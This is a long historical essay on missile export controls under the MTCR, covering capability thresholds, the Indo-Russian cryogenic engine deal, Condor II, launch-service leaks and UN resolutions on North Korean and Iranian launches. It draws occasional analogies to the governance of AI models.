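Limits on how an item is used do not lower its classification. The Annex requires governments to determine range "independently of any external factors such as operational restrictions", including limits from telemetry and data links. A seller's promise that the buyer will never fly a rocket beyond 250 km therefore has no effect on the rocket's classification. A drone that can fly 800 km on a full tank has a range of 800 km, even if its operator loses radio contact after 200 km.

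Partial fuelling does not take a rocket out of Category I either, because the calculation assumes full tanks. With only 2,600 kg of propellant loaded, the example rocket would carry 500 kg about 280 km, but it would still be Category I because its tanks hold 3,300 kg. To bring it below the threshold with the same dry mass and engine, its designers would have to fit smaller tanks that held less than about 2,700 kg.

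The Annex also measures a rocket's range along the trajectory that makes it longest. A sounding rocket usually flies almost straight up and comes down near its launch site, but governments classify it by how far it would go on a flatter path. Limits programmed into the guidance computer don't reduce the measured range either, because new instructions would send the rocket along a different path. By contrast, a built-in speed limit can keep a satellite-navigation receiver off the control list.

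Under these definitions, a limit seems to count only if it is part of the hardware, rather than dependent on instructions, habits or promises. For AI models, filters and access rules would clearly be external limits. Refusal training is harder to classify. It is part of the weights, as a tank is part of a rocket, but it resembles a flight program in that it affects how the model uses its abilities more than the abilities themselves.

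Governments took some time to settle how to measure range. The July 1994 Annex required them to consider the trade-off between range and payload but did not define either term. In 2002, Sokolski was still asking for uniform standards for determining the ranges and payloads of drones in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*. The present definitions were in the Annex by October 2016, the version that the handbook explains. Until members agreed on definitions, two governments could have put the same aircraft in different categories without either breaking a rule.

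### Published information and basic research

The regime controls knowledge as well as hardware. Its Annex defines *technology* as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product, whether conveyed in blueprints or through training and advice. The regime exempts two kinds of information.

The Annex's controls exempt two kinds of technology. The first is technology "in the public domain", which has been made available without restrictions on its further spread, even if it is copyrighted. The second is "basic scientific research", which the Annex defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. A published paper on combustion can therefore circulate freely, but an engine maker's unpublished test data for a controlled motor cannot.

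Software has a similar exemption, but its scope is less clear. The Annex exempts programs in the public domain, and programs that shops sell without restriction and buyers can install without much help. A note confines the whole exemption to "general purpose, mass market" software. On a literal reading, a specialised program for steering missiles would remain under control even after somebody posted it online. The definition of the public domain in the July 1994 Annex mentioned only technology, so the extension to software seems to have come later.

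The exemption is sensible for information that anyone can already look up, because refusing a licence for it would achieve nothing. But it also means that publishing information can end control over it, whatever the information makes possible. This mattered less for rockets because a reader of published designs still had to obtain the materials and learn to build the rocket, as the years India took to get from the Scout reports to the SLV-3 suggest. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip those steps, since the published file is the working product. A similar exemption for AI would therefore make the regime much less effective for the models that are easiest to copy.

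Under the software rules, approval to export an item also covers later corrections of software defects, so governments can let a supplier fix bugs without a new licence. A change that improves the item's capability or performance beyond fixing the defect needs a new decision.

### What the rule gains and what it costs

The main advantage of the 1987 rule is that officials can classify a rocket without judging anyone's intentions. Under a rule based on intentions, an official reviewing a sale to the Indian space programme in the 1970s would have had to predict the Agni missile, which India did not start developing until the 1980s. The programme's engineers may have had no missile in mind, and even an honest assurance from them would have been little help in predicting what a later government would do. By contrast, an exporter knows a rocket's mass, propellant and engine performance, and an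 official can check them.

A rule based on capability also applies to friendly countries and to rockets with legitimate purposes. Sokolski points out that large interceptors such as the Arrow, built to shoot down incoming missiles, are just over the Category I threshold. A rocket of that size could carry a crude nuclear warhead a significant distance. He therefore questioned a possible sale of the Arrow to India, and suggested that the United States might instead sell both India and Pakistan smaller Patriot interceptors, which are below the threshold.

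The threshold was less neutral than it looks, because it assumed an early nuclear warhead. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter, and they fit on rockets well below the 500 kg and 300 km limits, as Ozga (1994) explains. In 1992 members agreed to cover these weapons, and from January 1993 the regime included an end-use rule, under which governments judge what a missile of any size is meant to carry. The Arms Control Association describes this as a harder and more subjective assessment than the original one. The regime had to consider intent again for missiles below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have avoided that, but it would also have put many more harmless rockets and drones in Category I.

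Even with thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km, the rule covered machines that caused little concern. Large drones became the best-known example. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* says the United States loosened its treatment of drones from 2020 partly because this 1980s benchmark was becoming outdated. The founders tried to soften the rule's effect on launch vehicles with a clause in the Guidelines. Under that clause, the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs", or joint work on them between countries, as long as the programmes "could not contribute" to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. In 1987 the condition referred only to nuclear weapons.

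The clause gives peaceful space programmes little assurance that they can buy what they need, because it depends on whether a programme *could* contribute to missile development. By the MTCR's own account, launcher technology is virtually identical to missile technology, so nearly any programme that builds or buys orbital rockets could contribute. Cooperation on satellites, ground stations or scientific data fits the clause much more easily than the sale of a rocket stage. On the day of the announcement, the White House similarly promised to encourage peaceful cooperation in space, but only in ways "fully consistent" with American nonproliferation policy. A country that wanted a launcher for weather satellites therefore faced the same presumption of denial as one that wanted a missile, unless its supplier was prepared to take responsibility for how the country used the rocket.

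## 1989 to 2004: the rule applied to national space programmes

India's space agency ran into this presumption of denial over an engine for launching communications satellites. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) was developing a rocket for one-tonne Earth-observation satellites. The simplest way to make it much more powerful was to add an upper stage with a cryogenic engine, which would burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. According to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, an ISRO team produced a 15-volume report in 1983 on how India could build such an engine itself. The agency then spent years undecided about whether to build or buy one. The United States, Japan and France either refused to sell or asked an exorbitant price.

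In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry, for two finished stages and the technology to make more in India. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) gives the price as 2.35 billion rupees, or about $120 million, with an option on three further stages. American newspapers later put the price at $350 million, but the two figures may not cover the same things. The engine came from the Soviet Union's abandoned N1 Moon rocket and had never flown.

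The engine clearly fell within Category I of the MTCR's rules. It produced 7.5 tonnes of thrust, about 74,000 newtons, for about 720 seconds, giving a total impulse of some 53 million newton-seconds, nearly fifty times the Category I threshold for engines. The contract also included production technology and equipment, and the Guidelines barred all transfers of Category I production facilities.

Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the MTCR, but Bowen notes that Moscow had promised in June 1990 to follow the regime's Guidelines. That November the US Congress made sanctions mandatory for foreign organisations that traded in breach of the Guidelines. S. Chandrashekhar, an official in ISRO's launch vehicle office, warned his colleagues that sanctions would follow and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure, but by his own later account nobody at ISRO would listen.

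### Was a hydrogen engine any use in a missile?

The United States announced sanctions on both organisations on 11 May 1992. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) lists two-year bans on licensed American exports to them, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The bans affected well more than rockets, because ISRO bought parts for its communications satellites from Hughes, an American manufacturer (Martinez, *The Legal Implications of High Technology Export Controls for Commercial Activities*, 1992).

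Indian and Russian officials replied that the engine was useful only for peaceful launches. They had a good engineering argument, since an army could not keep a missile fuelled with liquid hydrogen ready for months. The Week says that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. This is true of hydrogen engines, but early missiles such as the R-7 used liquid oxygen, which is also cryogenic.

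American officials did not really answer this argument, because they thought their rule made it irrelevant. *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr 1992) quotes Richard Boucher, the State Department's deputy spokesman, as saying, "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." The line therefore had to depend on the technology. U. R. Rao, ISRO's chairman, called the MTCR's wording vague and said that even a bullock cart would violate it if the cart could carry five nuclear weapons. But the entry for engines set a numerical limit, which his engine far exceeded. Rao's complaint is a better objection to capability rules in general, since they can cover a machine that no army would choose.

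The know-how raised a more specific worry, because a country that learns to make high-speed turbopumps and to join the metals in a thrust chamber could plausibly use those skills on engines with storable fuel. Richard Speier, one of the MTCR's negotiators, also took the possibility of a hydrogen-fuelled missile seriously. Writing for the Arms Control Association in 2006, he cited reports that India planned an intercontinental missile with two solid-fuel stages from a satellite launcher and a third stage that might be the Russian cryogenic one. He conceded that such a missile would be slow to launch and easy to destroy on the ground, and concluded that it would make sense only for striking first. India has not fielded one.

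Protecting American launch companies seems unlikely to have been Washington's main aim, because the settlement that followed gave Russia, a far stronger competitor than India, a way into the same market. Indian officials still had reason to suspect that motive, since a working Indian launcher would have competed with American companies.

### July 1993: engines without the technology

Sanctions alone did not stop the sale. Russia, which had inherited the contract from the Soviet Union, held out for more than a year. In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened further sanctions and offered rewards if Russia gave way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993), American officials spoke of "billions" in possible contracts, including launches of American commercial satellites on Russian rockets. They also offered Russia a role in the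 planned space station.

The two governments agreed on 15 July that Russia would freeze the sale and renegotiate it. Russia could still ship some engines, but it would withhold the know-how and equipment for making them. One American official thought that an engine without the technology might sell for only $2 million or $3 million, which suggests that most of the contract's value lay in the technology. On 16 July a Russian official handed India's ambassador a note invoking *force majeure*, a clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing a contract.

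The cancellation infuriated politicians in Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* quotes the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, as saying that scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace". Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, defended the decision on financial grounds. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports his estimate that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. He also told parliament that cancelling would remove a potential competitor. This gave the Indian suspicion some support, though from the Russian side.

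The revised deal allowed India seven engines, four at first and three later. *Rocket Engines to India*, in The Moscow Times, reports that a minister assured the Indian parliament that no technology would come with them. The deal did not fully follow the presumption of denial, since complete Category I engines still went to a country outside the regime. But because a rocket stage flies only once, the sale gave India enough engines for seven launches without the means to make more stages.

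Sources disagree about how much of the technology India had already received. Glavkosmos said in July 1993 that it had transferred about 80 per cent and that the Indians were "ready to produce". An American diplomatic source said that the Indians could not complete an engine without the rest. Bowen cites reports that transfers continued after Russia had agreed to stop them, until 60 to 80 per cent was complete. Indian scientists told reporters that they had the drawings.

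### India's own engine

India's later experience supports the American diplomat's view. In April 1994 ISRO began developing its own engine, which closely followed the Russian design. Rao had said the previous July that a launcher with an Indian engine could fly in about four years, while his engineers privately guessed ten. ISRO first tested the engine on the ground in February 2000. The first flight, in April 2010, failed when a fuel pump shut down. On 5 January 2014 a launcher using the engine put a satellite into orbit, almost 20 years after the project began.

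According to The Hindu, the work took time because engineers had to master vacuum brazing, a way of joining metal parts in an airless furnace, to make the thrust chamber. They also had to build a turbopump in which gas at more than 500 °C drives pumps full of liquid hydrogen. Working alongside people who have already solved these problems helps more than drawings do, and Russia cancelled that part of the contract.

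The controls account for only part of the 20-year delay. India had closed an early cryogenic project in the 1970s, according to the Indian magazine Frontline, and then lost most of the 1980s to indecision. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) attributes much of the lost time to American pressure but the later delays to purely technical problems, some of them in stages that did not use hydrogen. ISRO's engineers estimated in 1993 that they would need ten years without help, which was about half of the eventual wait.

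The controls did not stop the launcher from flying either. The Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV) first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage. It carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of the 2.5 tonnes ISRO had planned, partly because the Russian stages were heavier and less efficient than promised.

India's missiles did not need the engine. By 2006 Speier counted three versions of the Agni, with ranges of about 700, 2,000 and 3,000 km. Bowen may be right that India's missile programme would have advanced much further without the wider embargo, but refusing this particular technology mainly delayed a satellite launcher. India later joined the MTCR, and in December 2025 the head of Russia's space agency was again discussing engine sales and production in India, according to The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025).

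### Condor II

Argentina's Condor II was a harder test of the regime's members, because the civilian label was unconvincing and their own companies were supplying the parts. Argentina presented it as a satellite launcher, but it was to have a range of 800 to 1,000 km, and Egypt and Iraq helped to pay for it. In the winter of 1987 to 1988 it emerged that many West European firms were providing technology and expertise. Some were from countries that had just helped to found the MTCR, and others were from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. In July 1988 American intelligence reported that the ultimate aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

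The members made Condor II a priority at their first policy meeting, in Rome that September. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their export controls, and the supply of parts eventually stopped. Carlos Menem, who became Argentina's president in 1989, cancelled the contract with the Consen Group, the company managing the missile's development, and banned moving the production equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 1991 he put a new civilian space agency in charge. His decree, according to NTI, ordered the missile's parts "dismantled or reconverted" and kept Argentina's right to peaceful space technology.

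The air force resisted. Argentina shipped a large load of missile material through Spain in January 1993, but the United States said that key parts were missing, and sources told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that hard-line officers were withholding them. The United States offered to sponsor Argentina's membership of the MTCR if it gave up everything sensitive, and Argentina joined that year.

Bowen says Condor II ended largely because of the embargo and American pressure. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, more cautiously credit the regime with a contributory role alongside diplomatic and economic pressure and incentives. The timing supports the cautious version. Menem took office during hyperinflation, wanted good relations with Washington and was trying to bring the armed forces under civilian control. Iraq, one of the two paying customers,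 came under a United Nations trade embargo in August 1990 after it invaded Kuwait. The export controls could not have made the air force hand over the parts, but they probably made the missile slower and more expensive to build, and so easier to give up for a president who had other reasons to do so.

Argentina later resumed work on launchers. NTI records a second test of the Tronador I, a small liquid-fuelled rocket, in May 2008. Argentina's space agency insisted that the project had started from scratch, because officials knew that people abroad still associated the name Condor with missiles.

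### The 1993 bargain on membership

Until 1993 the United States generally refused to supply MTCR-controlled items for any country's space launchers, even if the country was an MTCR member. It also discouraged countries from developing new launchers by arguing that they would never pay for themselves. The Pentagon had commissioned Chow's study for RAND partly to make that case, using Brazil as the example, and American diplomats used its reasoning to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their launcher projects.

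In September 1993 the Clinton administration changed its terms for supporting a country's bid to join the regime. The country would have to accept international nonproliferation standards, enforce effective export controls and abandon its offensive ballistic missiles, but it could keep its space launcher. After joining, it could apply for American launch technology, and officials would judge each request individually. The United States still would not support launchers in countries outside the regime.

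Bowen compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and keep the right to civilian reactors. The new policy relied more on trust than the original rule did. A member's launcher was as easy to convert as before, but the United States was now prepared to treat it differently because of that country's promises and export laws. Several members of Congress objected, including Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman, who said that the policy would undermine efforts to limit missiles. Other critics warned of a "missile supermarket" that countries would join to get missile technology. *Fighting Proliferation* raises a similar objection to proposals for a global missile treaty, in which the compensation for disarming would often be the technology that nonproliferation seeks to restrict.

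The United States made exceptions from the start. Russia kept its long-range missiles when it joined in 1995, and Ukraine kept its Scuds when it joined in 1998. Washington treated South Africa more strictly than the published policy required. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, it made its support conditional on South Africa ending its launcher programme as well.

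### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa had built its launcher with Israeli help. In September 1991 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor, the state arms company, for receiving rocket technology from Israel. It also threatened sanctions on Israeli firms, and Israel agreed to follow the MTCR Guidelines. South Africa ended the launcher programme about two years before it joined the regime in 1995. Its government said it wanted to allay suspicion and qualify for membership, and that it had concluded a South African launcher could not compete with established ones.

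American diplomats had used the same commercial argument, and Bowen treats the outcome as a success for that approach. But a government making a concession under pressure has good reason to call it good business, so the statement is weak evidence of motive. The rocket had also lost its military purpose, since South Africa's war in Angola and Namibia had ended by 1989 and the country had dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991. The end of the war and political change at home explain why South Africa no longer wanted a missile, but American pressure and the offer of membership better explain why it also gave up the launcher.

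Brazil kept its launcher, the VLS, and faced severe controls on it. The Bush administration persuaded France not to transfer engine technology to Brazil. In 1992 the administration put the VLS on a published list of missile projects, alongside Brazil's military rockets, as a Brazilian diplomatic cable held by the Wilson Center (1992) shows. There was reason for concern, because Brazil had earlier used civilian rocket technology in its missile designs and had sold arms to Iran and Iraq.

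American agencies disagreed about how to apply the policy. Brazil had sent seven rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal. The Pentagon thought returning them would clearly violate American missile policy. The State Department feared that keeping them would weaken Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, who favoured nonproliferation. The United States returned the casings, and the State Department then said it had revoked all such licences for the future.

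Bowen says the embargo brought the VLS to "a virtual standstill". According to the journalist Tim Furniss, the programme's manager, Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, told a Brazilian newspaper that his team had got around the embargo by buying some parts on the international black market. Ribeiro said the team had solved the guidance problem by buying components and software separately instead of a complete unit. The suppliers were in Russia, France, Italy and Germany, and some parts even came from the United States.

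Some of the delay must have had other causes, because Brazil had first planned to launch the VLS rocket in 1985, two years before the MTCR's founders announced the regime. Brazil was then in a debt crisis. After giving up its offensive missile programmes and passing export control laws, it joined the regime in 1995 and became eligible to import launch technology legally. The programme had evidently lacked more than access to foreign suppliers, because the rocket still failed in flight in 1997 and 1999. In August 2003 the third one caught fire on its pad at Alcântara, killing 21 people.

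### Know-how from a launch service

Export controls can also fail when no hardware is transferred. From 1990 American companies sent satellites to China for launch on its Long March rockets. Launches of satellites built by Hughes failed in December 1992 and January 1995. In February 1996 a rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed seconds after take-off. Insurers would not cover further flights until independent engineers had checked the Chinese explanation of the crash, so Loral organised a review that included specialists from Hughes.

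Chinese investigators had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers suggested that they also examine another part, which turned out to be at fault. Loral sent the review's findings to China without a State Department licence. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had both passed on information that could make Chinese missiles, as well as launchers, more reliable. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million settlement in 2003. Congress had already moved commercial satellites back to the stricter munitions list.

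It is hard to establish how much China's missiles gained from the advice, since Chinese engineers might have found the fault themselves. But the engineers who advised them could give useful help without shipping a controlled part. They were doing what any customer's engineers would do after losing a satellite, and advice about why a launcher failed can also apply to a missile. In 2006, Speier cited the case as a warning about launching American satellites on Indian rockets.

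### Technology safeguards agreements

Governments had tried to prevent such leaks with *technology safeguards agreements*, under which one country launches another's satellite, or provides a launch site for its rocket, without getting access to the technology. The United States signed one with China in 1988. Typically the hardware arrives in sealed containers, and only people approved by the owner's government may enter the rooms where it is kept. Monitors from that government attend technical discussions, and the host must return any debris after a crash. The host learns as little as possible about the hardware, much as a customer can use a hosted AI model without receiving its weights.

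These arrangements protect hardware well while it is under guard. They are weaker after a failed launch, when engineers on both sides want to know what went wrong. Loral's review took place at that stage.

The host country may also dislike the terms. In April 2000 Brazil and the United States signed an agreement covering the Alcântara launch base, which lies close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket the most help. The agreement reserved areas of the base for people the United States had authorised, and it barred Brazil from spending launch income on developing its own rockets. Brazil had by then been an MTCR member for five years. Many Brazilian legislators saw the terms as an affront to national sovereignty, and Brazil's Congress never approved the agreement. A separate arrangement with Ukraine offered Brazil joint work on a launcher, but it depended commercially on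 the American agreement because American customers dominated the launch market. A revised agreement with the United States came into force only in December 2019.

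## 1998 to 2025: UN and voluntary rules on rocket launches

Export controls restrain suppliers, so they do little about a country that builds its own rockets. On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 over Japan without announcing it. Four days later it claimed that the rocket had put a satellite into orbit, though nobody outside the country found one. Other governments had no sale to block, and they had not agreed on any rule against the launch. When they began writing such rules, they had to decide whether launching a satellite should count as testing a missile.

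### The Hague Code of Conduct

The first attempt was a voluntary code of conduct. According to the Arms Control Association, members of the MTCR conceived it in 1999 and finished a draft in September 2001. The European Union then brought in countries outside the MTCR, and the code began in November 2002 as the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, with more than 90 subscribing states. Any state may join, because the code covers a country's own rockets as well as its exports.

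The text, which appears in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC*, sets out two main duties:

- Before each launch or test flight, a subscriber notifies the others of the rocket's general class, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction.
- Once a year, it outlines its rocket policies and launch sites, and declares how many rockets of each class it launched in the previous year.

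Both duties cover missiles and space launchers, so a government cannot avoid giving notice by calling its rocket a launcher. Subscribers may keep commercial secrets about their launchers. They agree to consider inviting foreign observers to their launch sites, as France did at its spaceport in French Guiana in December 2022.

Subscribers to the code recognise that space launch programmes "should not be used to conceal Ballistic Missile programmes". They promise to be vigilant when helping another country's space programme, since it may hide missile work. The code contains no test for telling a genuine space programme from a cover. Under the code, openness about a programme "does not serve as justification" for it, so a country that properly announces a satellite launch cannot cite the announcement as proof that the launch was acceptable.

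The Hague Code of Conduct has no means of enforcement. Subscribing states make decisions by consensus and exchange declarations on a restricted website that Austria runs. Nobody verifies the declarations, and outsiders cannot tell how many states file them. Brockmann and Héau, in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a review for SIPRI, therefore find the code's effect over 20 years "difficult to discern". The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but they attribute this partly to countries scrapping Soviet-era missiles. Subscribers have also failed to agree on which activities require a notice.

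The code's launch notices are probably its most useful product, because they make a neighbour less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Subscribers kept exchanging them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though a quarrel over the war ended that year's meeting a day early. But critics have accused Russia of giving late or vague notices, according to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *The political side of missiles*. China and Pakistan have never joined the code, nor have Iran and North Korea, whose satellite launches caused the longest disputes.

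### North Korea and the satellite defence

The UN Security Council could impose duties on countries that had not agreed to them. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that the country conduct no further "launch of a ballistic missile" but did not mention satellites.

North Korea apparently prepared its next launch with that gap in mind. In February 2009 it announced that it would launch a communications satellite. In March it said it had joined the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves space free for all states to use "without discrimination of any kind". It also gave the international aviation and shipping organisations a launch window of 4 to 8 April. This was much of the notice that the Hague Code asks subscribers to give. The rocket flew on 5 April, but nothing reached orbit.

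Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* describes a Council divided over the launch. China and Russia argued that it was legal under the right to use space peacefully, unless the rocket turned out to have carried no satellite. Under that argument, the launch's legality depended on the rocket's payload, which had fallen into the Pacific. The United States, Japan and the European members replied that Resolution 1718 barred North Korea from using ballistic missile technology for any purpose. In *US Ambassador Rice on UN Security Council meeting*, Rice (2009) told reporters that "what was launched is not the issue", because the launch had used missile technology.

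On 13 April the Council settled on a statement by its president, a weaker instrument than a resolution. UN News' *Security Council condemns DPR Korea's recent launch* reports that the Council found that the launch contravened Resolution 1718 and demanded no "further launch". The members had agreed not to specify what kind of launch they meant. When a reporter asked Rice whether the rocket had been a missile or a satellite, she said the draft "characterizes this as a launch", according to a transcript from the Acronym Institute.

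After North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May 2009, the UN Security Council demanded in *Resolution 1874 (2009)* that the country not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology", so North Korea could no longer defend a launch by saying it carried a satellite.

The new wording made breaches easier to establish. When North Korea's next satellite launch failed, on 13 April 2012, the UN Security Council took three days to condemn it, compared with eight in 2009. Its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2012) called any such launch a serious violation "even if characterized as a satellite launch or space launch vehicle". China and Russia may also have been more impatient with North Korea by then, so the wording may not fully explain the faster response.

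The drawback was that the ban also covered civil launches. The Council could accept this because the ban applied to one country with a nuclear weapons programme, while Japan and India went on launching satellites. In 2009 the United States and its allies had defended their stricter reading on that ground, saying they did not question the general right to use space.

North Korea ignored the ban. It put satellites into orbit in December 2012 and February 2016, and again in November 2023 after two failures that year. Another launch failed in May 2024. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of up to seven experts to investigate breaches of the sanctions, but a Russian veto in March 2024 ended its work.

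### Iran and the words "designed to be"

The UN Security Council did not take up Iran's first satellite launch, in February 2009. In June 2010 it adopted Resolution 1929, which placed binding restrictions on Iran's missile activity. Five years later it replaced that resolution with Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. *Do Iran's New Space Launchers Violate International Law?* (Hurd 2019) reports that Russia and China had wanted the missile restrictions removed, and that the American negotiators considered keeping any of them a success.

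| Resolution | Country | Form of the rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | North Korea | The Council "demands" | A "launch of a ballistic missile" |
| 1874 (2009) | North Korea | The Council "demands" | "Any launch using ballistic missile technology" |
| 1929 (2010) | Iran | The Council "decides" that Iran "shall not" | Activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using ballistic missile technology |
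| 2231 (2015) | Iran | Iran "is called upon" not to | Activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using "such" technology |

The change of verb weakened the legal duty. Lawyers usually treat a provision as binding if the Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and "decides" something. In Resolution 2231, the Council listed the paragraphs with which states "shall comply". It left the missile paragraph off that list and only "called upon" states to comply with it. Hurd concludes that Iran had no legal obligation to stop developing launchers. This argument was weaker for North Korea, because in Resolution 1874 the Council also decided that the country "shall suspend" all activities related to its missile programme.

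Iran relied even more on the words "designed to be". According to its UN mission's *Letter dated 13 September 2021* (2021), the negotiators began with the sentence from Resolution 1929 and, after long talks, added those words to exclude Iran's missiles, which Iran describes as designed only for conventional warheads. Iran argued that if the paragraph did not cover those missiles, it could hardly cover rockets designed to launch satellites. Iran also objected that Western governments measured nuclear capability by the MTCR's Category I threshold. Resolution 2231 does not mention the MTCR, which Iran called an informal understanding among only 35 states.

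Western governments based their objections on the launchers' technology. After Iran tested its Simorgh launcher in July 2017, the United States, France, Germany and Britain called the test "inconsistent" with Resolution 2231, as Iran Watch's *Iran's Compliance with UNSCR 2231* reports. The US mission to the UN (2022) complained about the Qased, a launcher that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had used to orbit a satellite. France, Germany, Britain and Israel objected to another Qased launch in September 2023. The UN Secretary-General (2023) recorded their argument that it used technology from a missile "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". That phrase matches the wording of the 2010 resolution and omits the words negotiators added in 2015.

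Iran had the better case on the text, since reading "designed to be capable" as "capable" ignores the added words. Its engineering case was weaker. The letter claims that space launchers cannot deliver nuclear weapons. Hurd also doubted that the Simorgh met the MTCR's threshold, because it had not yet put a 90 kg satellite into orbit. But meeting the threshold takes far less speed than reaching orbit, so a rocket of about 80 tonnes that comes close to orbit would almost certainly meet it.

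Iran's Qased rocket shows why a test of design purpose is hard to apply even in good faith. A satellite launcher built with missile technology may have a peaceful purpose although its parts were designed for a weapon, and the word "such" in Resolution 2231 does not settle which design counts. Other governments also could not easily check what Iranian engineers had intended, since Iran held most of the evidence. A rule against AI models "designed" for harmful use would leave similar room for dispute, because someone who publishes a model without its refusal training can call it a research tool.

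The Council never resolved the dispute. According to DefenceTalk, China's ambassador said that the July 2017 launch was not "within the scope" of the nuclear agreement. Russia rejected using the MTCR's definitions to interpret the resolution. Iran's letter cites nine UN documents from 2016 to 2020 as evidence that Council members had not agreed on whether the resolution covered Iran's launches.

Iran kept launching rockets under both resolutions. It put small satellites into orbit in 2011, 2012 and 2015, while the stricter Resolution 1929 was in force. Under Resolution 2231 it flew the Simorgh several times, mostly without success, and reached orbit with the Qased. The Council's wording stopped neither Iran nor North Korea from launching, but it mattered more to other governments. An observed launch was enough for them to show that North Korea had broken the rule that applied to it, while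 with Iran they had to argue about intentions.

### The restored sanctions on Iran

Resolution 2231 included a "snapback" procedure for restoring the earlier sanctions. If a party to the nuclear deal notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

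France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A vote on 19 September to continue the sanctions relief failed, with only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that a week later the same four countries voted for a delay, nine voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York. The US State Department, quoted by Rudaw, listed six restored resolutions, including Resolution 1929. On the Western view, Iran is therefore again bound by a rule that covers missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons, whatever its engineers intend.

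Iran, Russia and China deny that any of this took legal effect. Iran's mission to the UN argues in a letter that the Europeans bypassed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). If Russia is right, no Security Council rule on missiles or launchers now applies to Iran.

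The disagreement has left the restored rules without independent monitoring. The return of the sanctions also revived a panel of experts, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members supported it, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team of like-minded governments outside the Council, as replaced the North Korea panel.

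## 2001 to 2026: missile controls loosened, and what they achieved

The United States was making exceptions to the capability rule while Western governments were relying on that rule to tell Iran that a satellite launcher counted as a missile. The exceptions first covered drones, and later launchers and missiles for friendly countries.

### How the threshold aged

The threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range comes from a Pentagon working group of June 1983, according to Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The group based the payload on a nuclear laboratory's estimate of how much early warheads would weigh, and the range on the geography of Korea.

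Drones at that time were mostly one-way targets for testing missiles or very short-range surveillance craft, as Horowitz (2017) explains, so it made sense to group them with missiles. Later drones carried out surveillance or strikes and returned to base. Large ones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk met the Category I definition, though few people thought of them as nuclear delivery systems.

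Manufacturers could design drones that stayed below the threshold. General Atomics designed the Predator XP, a Category II version of an American drone, for export after requests from the United Arab Emirates, according to Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*. Buyers could also turn to other countries. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts 18 more countries that obtained them by 2019, 11 of which bought from China. China is not a member of the MTCR, although it agreed in 1992 to follow its Guidelines.

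### July 2020: a speed limit for drones

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Cruise missiles would stay under the strict rule. Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge, writes in his New Paradigms Forum paper that members discussed the idea at five technical meetings and two plenaries. The regime decides by consensus, and some members would not agree. On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change for its own exports.

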